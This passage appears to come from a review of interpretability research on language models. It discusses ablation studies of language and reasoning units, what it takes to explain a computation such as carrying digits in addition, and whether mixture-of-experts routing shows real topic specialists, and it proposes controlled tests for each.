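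The comparison between domains is also a demanding control because units chosen for another domain, unlike most random units, strongly affect some of the model's answers. If the damage came only from disturbing influential units, it should have been about as large across domains as within them.

Han and colleagues found that changing the language units barely affected performance on other tasks, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues found that removing theirs severely impaired performance on all tasks. The two groups selected different units. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose units that distinguish sentences from nonsense, which a model may need for reading any text. Han and colleagues chose units that affect particular points of grammar and word meaning, and a model can often solve a problem despite a grammatical slip.

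Some of the similarity within a domain could come from the form of the questions. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks used the same layout, with two solved examples followed by a new case, and nine of the 20 formal tasks were arithmetic. Units that handle a particular layout would be useful for several tasks in one domain. Han and colleagues found that similar meanings in the prompts didn't explain all of the overlap. They also tested GPT-2, an older model that can't solve the reasoning problems. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. This suggests that the finer divisions depend on being able to do the tasks, although GPT-2 also differs from the other models in size and training.

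### From necessary units to an explanation

A record of activity can support three kinds of claim about a component. The first is that its activity correlates with a task, as the values in Galactica did with a topic. The second is that the component is necessary for the task, which requires a removal test. The third is an explanation of the computation, which describes what the component receives, what it does with this input and how later components use the result.

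Han and colleagues provide strong evidence that some groups of units are necessary, but they don't explain how those units add 86 and 15. The units could store the answers to common sums, carry digits as a person would on paper, or use some method that people don't. Disturbing the units could greatly reduce accuracy in all three cases.

An explanation should lead to predictions that the removal test can't provide. If a group of units carries the 1 in addition, disturbing it should affect 86 + 15, where the last digits add up to 11, but not 82 + 15, where they add up to 7. If the units store whole answers instead, there is no reason to expect this pattern of errors. An experimenter could test both kinds of sum on numbers that weren't used to choose the units.

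Jonas and Kording apply a similar standard to the chip. Engineers know how each module's output depends on its input, and can often name several circuits that would do the same job. Activity records can help test a proposed account of this kind, but none of the methods Jonas and Kording tried produced one from the records alone.

### Are the chosen experts specialists?

The router in an MoE model picks different experts for different texts, which makes the experts look like specialists. The differences Ding and colleagues found between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia correlate with the topic, but they don't show that any expert holds medical knowledge.

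Vocabulary is again a possible explanation, because prompts about different illnesses contain different words. Routing also differs enough between individual tokens that Nuriyev and Kulp could usually identify a token from its routing alone. An expert that often runs for medical text may therefore be responding to particular words or word fragments, which could also appear in text on other subjects.

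The chosen experts may not always be necessary either, since Yoon and colleagues could often replace them with little effect. But the replacements may have had similar abilities, and the experiment didn't compare topics, so it can't show whether any expert specializes in medicine.

A direct test would identify the experts that run most often for one topic, such as haemophilia, disable them, and measure performance on new questions about that topic and others. As a control, the test should also disable other experts that process about as many tokens, because disabling any heavily used expert could reduce performance. The new questions should avoid the wording of the original texts, to separate knowledge of haemophilia from a response to the word.

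Developers can also train experts to specialise. Han and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which AlKhamissi and others gave a model's experts roles based on the brain's networks. The model kept its reasoning performance and became easier to interpret and steer. In such a model, knowing which expert ran would be more informative, because the developers chose its role in advance. With an ordinary router, researchers have to find each expert's role by experiment.
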